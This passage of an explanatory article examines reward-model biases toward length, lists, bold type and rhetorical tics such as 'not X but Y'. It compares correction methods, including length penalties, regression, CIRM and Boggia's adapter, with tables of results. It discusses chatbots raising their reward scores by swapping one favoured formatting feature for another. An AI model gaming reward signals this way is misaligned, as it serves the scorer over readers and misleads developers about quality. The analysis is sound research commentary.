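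Chatbots trained with the edited reward model also gave shorter answers than those trained with the original. The original lengthened Qwen3 4B's average answer from 274 words to 331, while the edited one lengthened it to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the shorter answers slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama 3.2 3B, quality was almost the same with either reward model. These tests measured verbosity and flattery, so the effect on headers and bullets is still unknown.

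### Replacing one fixed style with another

The simplest correction subtracts points for a feature wherever it appears. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two corrections for length: a fixed penalty per character, and a regression that estimates how much of each score comes from length. They used RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is only sometimes right. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy.

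| Correction | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

The uncorrected reward model did far better when the right answer was more elaborate. After the regression, it did better when the right answer was simpler, by about half the original gap. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the reversal. On GRM, the same regression worked almost perfectly, with accuracy between 67% and 70% in all three columns. A correction that makes one reward model nearly neutral can therefore overshoot in another.

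A single penalty on lists, however well tuned, can't make a chatbot choose the right layout for each question. In the earlier example, annotators preferred lists for 80% of how-to questions and 40% of personal ones, but the reward model gave every list the same bonus of 0.41. Subtracting 0.41 cancels the bonus, and the chatbot uses lists in 40% of its answers to both kinds of question, as it did before training. Subtracting 0.82 turns the bonus into a penalty of the same size. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, lists then fall to about 1% of answers to both kinds, including how-to questions, where annotators usually preferred them.

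To reward layouts that suit the request, developers need to know which layout readers want for each request, and counting bullets can't show that. Developers could adapt counterfactual augmentation by writing the same answer in both plain and structured layouts and asking readers which they prefer, instead of assuming that the plain version is better. They would need new labels for many kinds of request, and those labels would often conflict. Caoui's estimates suggest that formatting preferences vary more between users than between prompts, and a reward model given only the prompt and the answer can't identify the user.

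*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) shows how hard it is to hit a target that depends on context. It studies a different habit, a rhetorical figure in which a writer denies one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." To reduce it, Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a finished model, on the plainer version from each of 797 pairs of Italian texts. The coefficient α sets the adapter's strength. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B used the rhetorical figure per 10,000 words.

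| α | Speeches | Promotional text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Boggia puts the human rate at about 14 for speeches and 12 for arguments. Setting α to 0.75 almost exactly matches the human rate for arguments but removes the figure from speeches altogether. Matching the human rate for speeches would require a setting between 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.25 the adapter made the figure more common in promotional text. Each genre had only two prompts with six answers per prompt, so the individual numbers are rough, but they suggest that one setting is unlikely to suit every genre.

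The training method also mattered, because a model can learn to rank plainer text higher without becoming more likely to write it. An earlier adapter, trained with DPO on 570 pairs, learned that ranking on its training pairs, but it raised the rate in new text from 60.3 to 68.9.

### Does removing one habit bring another?

Chatbots could stay heavily formatted by replacing one kind of formatting with another. If a reward model gives extra points for both lists and bold type, and developers remove only the points for lists, the chatbot can still raise its score with bold type. Something similar may have happened to OffsetBias-RM, a reward model whose extra training weakened its preference for bold type but strengthened its preference for lists.

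The figure of speech that Boggia studied could plausibly replace formatting, because it also adds emphasis and works in plain paragraphs. *Artificial Epanorthosis* compares three sizes of Claude with human writing in seven English genres. In speeches, Claude used the figure of speech 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the genre closest to ordinary chat, Claude used it only 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. The other five genres showed no clear difference, and neither of these two differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making seven comparisons.

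The counts may be off by more than that. In a check on Italian text, only 17% of the passages that Boggia's detector flagged in human writing contained the figure, compared with 82% in model writing. If the English detector wrongly flags passages at the same rates, and misses equally many cases in both kinds of text, people actually used the figure about 2.5 times per 10,000 words of speeches and Claude about 27 times. The excess would then be elevenfold instead of twofold, and the shortfall in informal answers would nearly disappear. The Italian human rates of 12 and 14 could be too high for the same reason, which would make them poor targets for a correction.

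A one-line instruction to avoid the figure reduced its use by 72% in Claude's Italian speeches and 70% in its arguments. None of the three models matched people, because Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure entirely, while Haiku only halved its use. If all three wrote about the same amount, Haiku still used it around 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, more than twice the supposed human rate. Boggia's conclusion that the instruction brought Claude back to roughly the human rate therefore relies on a misleading average.

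Users have found workarounds. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* describes a Reddit user's advice to paste Claude's output into another chatbot and have it copyedit the text under a strict ban on the tic. Boggia tested a similar second pass, and it removed every instance. Having the model write six answers and keeping the one with the fewest instances cut the rate by about two-thirds. Neither test measured what the model wrote in place of the tic, so a second pass might replace one mannerism with another.

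Comparing model versions is the most direct way to look for such a swap, but few comparisons exist. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4.1 used plenty of markdown and em dashes, while the newer GPT-5.4 used no markdown and only 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words. Both habits declined, which is some evidence against a simple swap. But the markdown may have disappeared because he tested the models through OpenAI's API, where GPT-5 doesn't use markdown by default. Two months after those tests, OpenAI was still reducing bullets in ChatGPT.

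An OpenAI representative acknowledged in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic* that ChatGPT uses the "not X but Y" construction too often, and said the company was working to broaden ChatGPT's repertoire. The construction might have become more common as em dashes declined, or people might have started to notice it once more obvious signs of AI writing became less common. To find out which, researchers would have to give successive versions of a chatbot the same prompts, in both the app and the API, and count the same features in every answer. They would need to count signposting sentences and summary lines as well as headers, lists and bold type, since a chatbot can structure an answer as heavily with sentences as with formatting.
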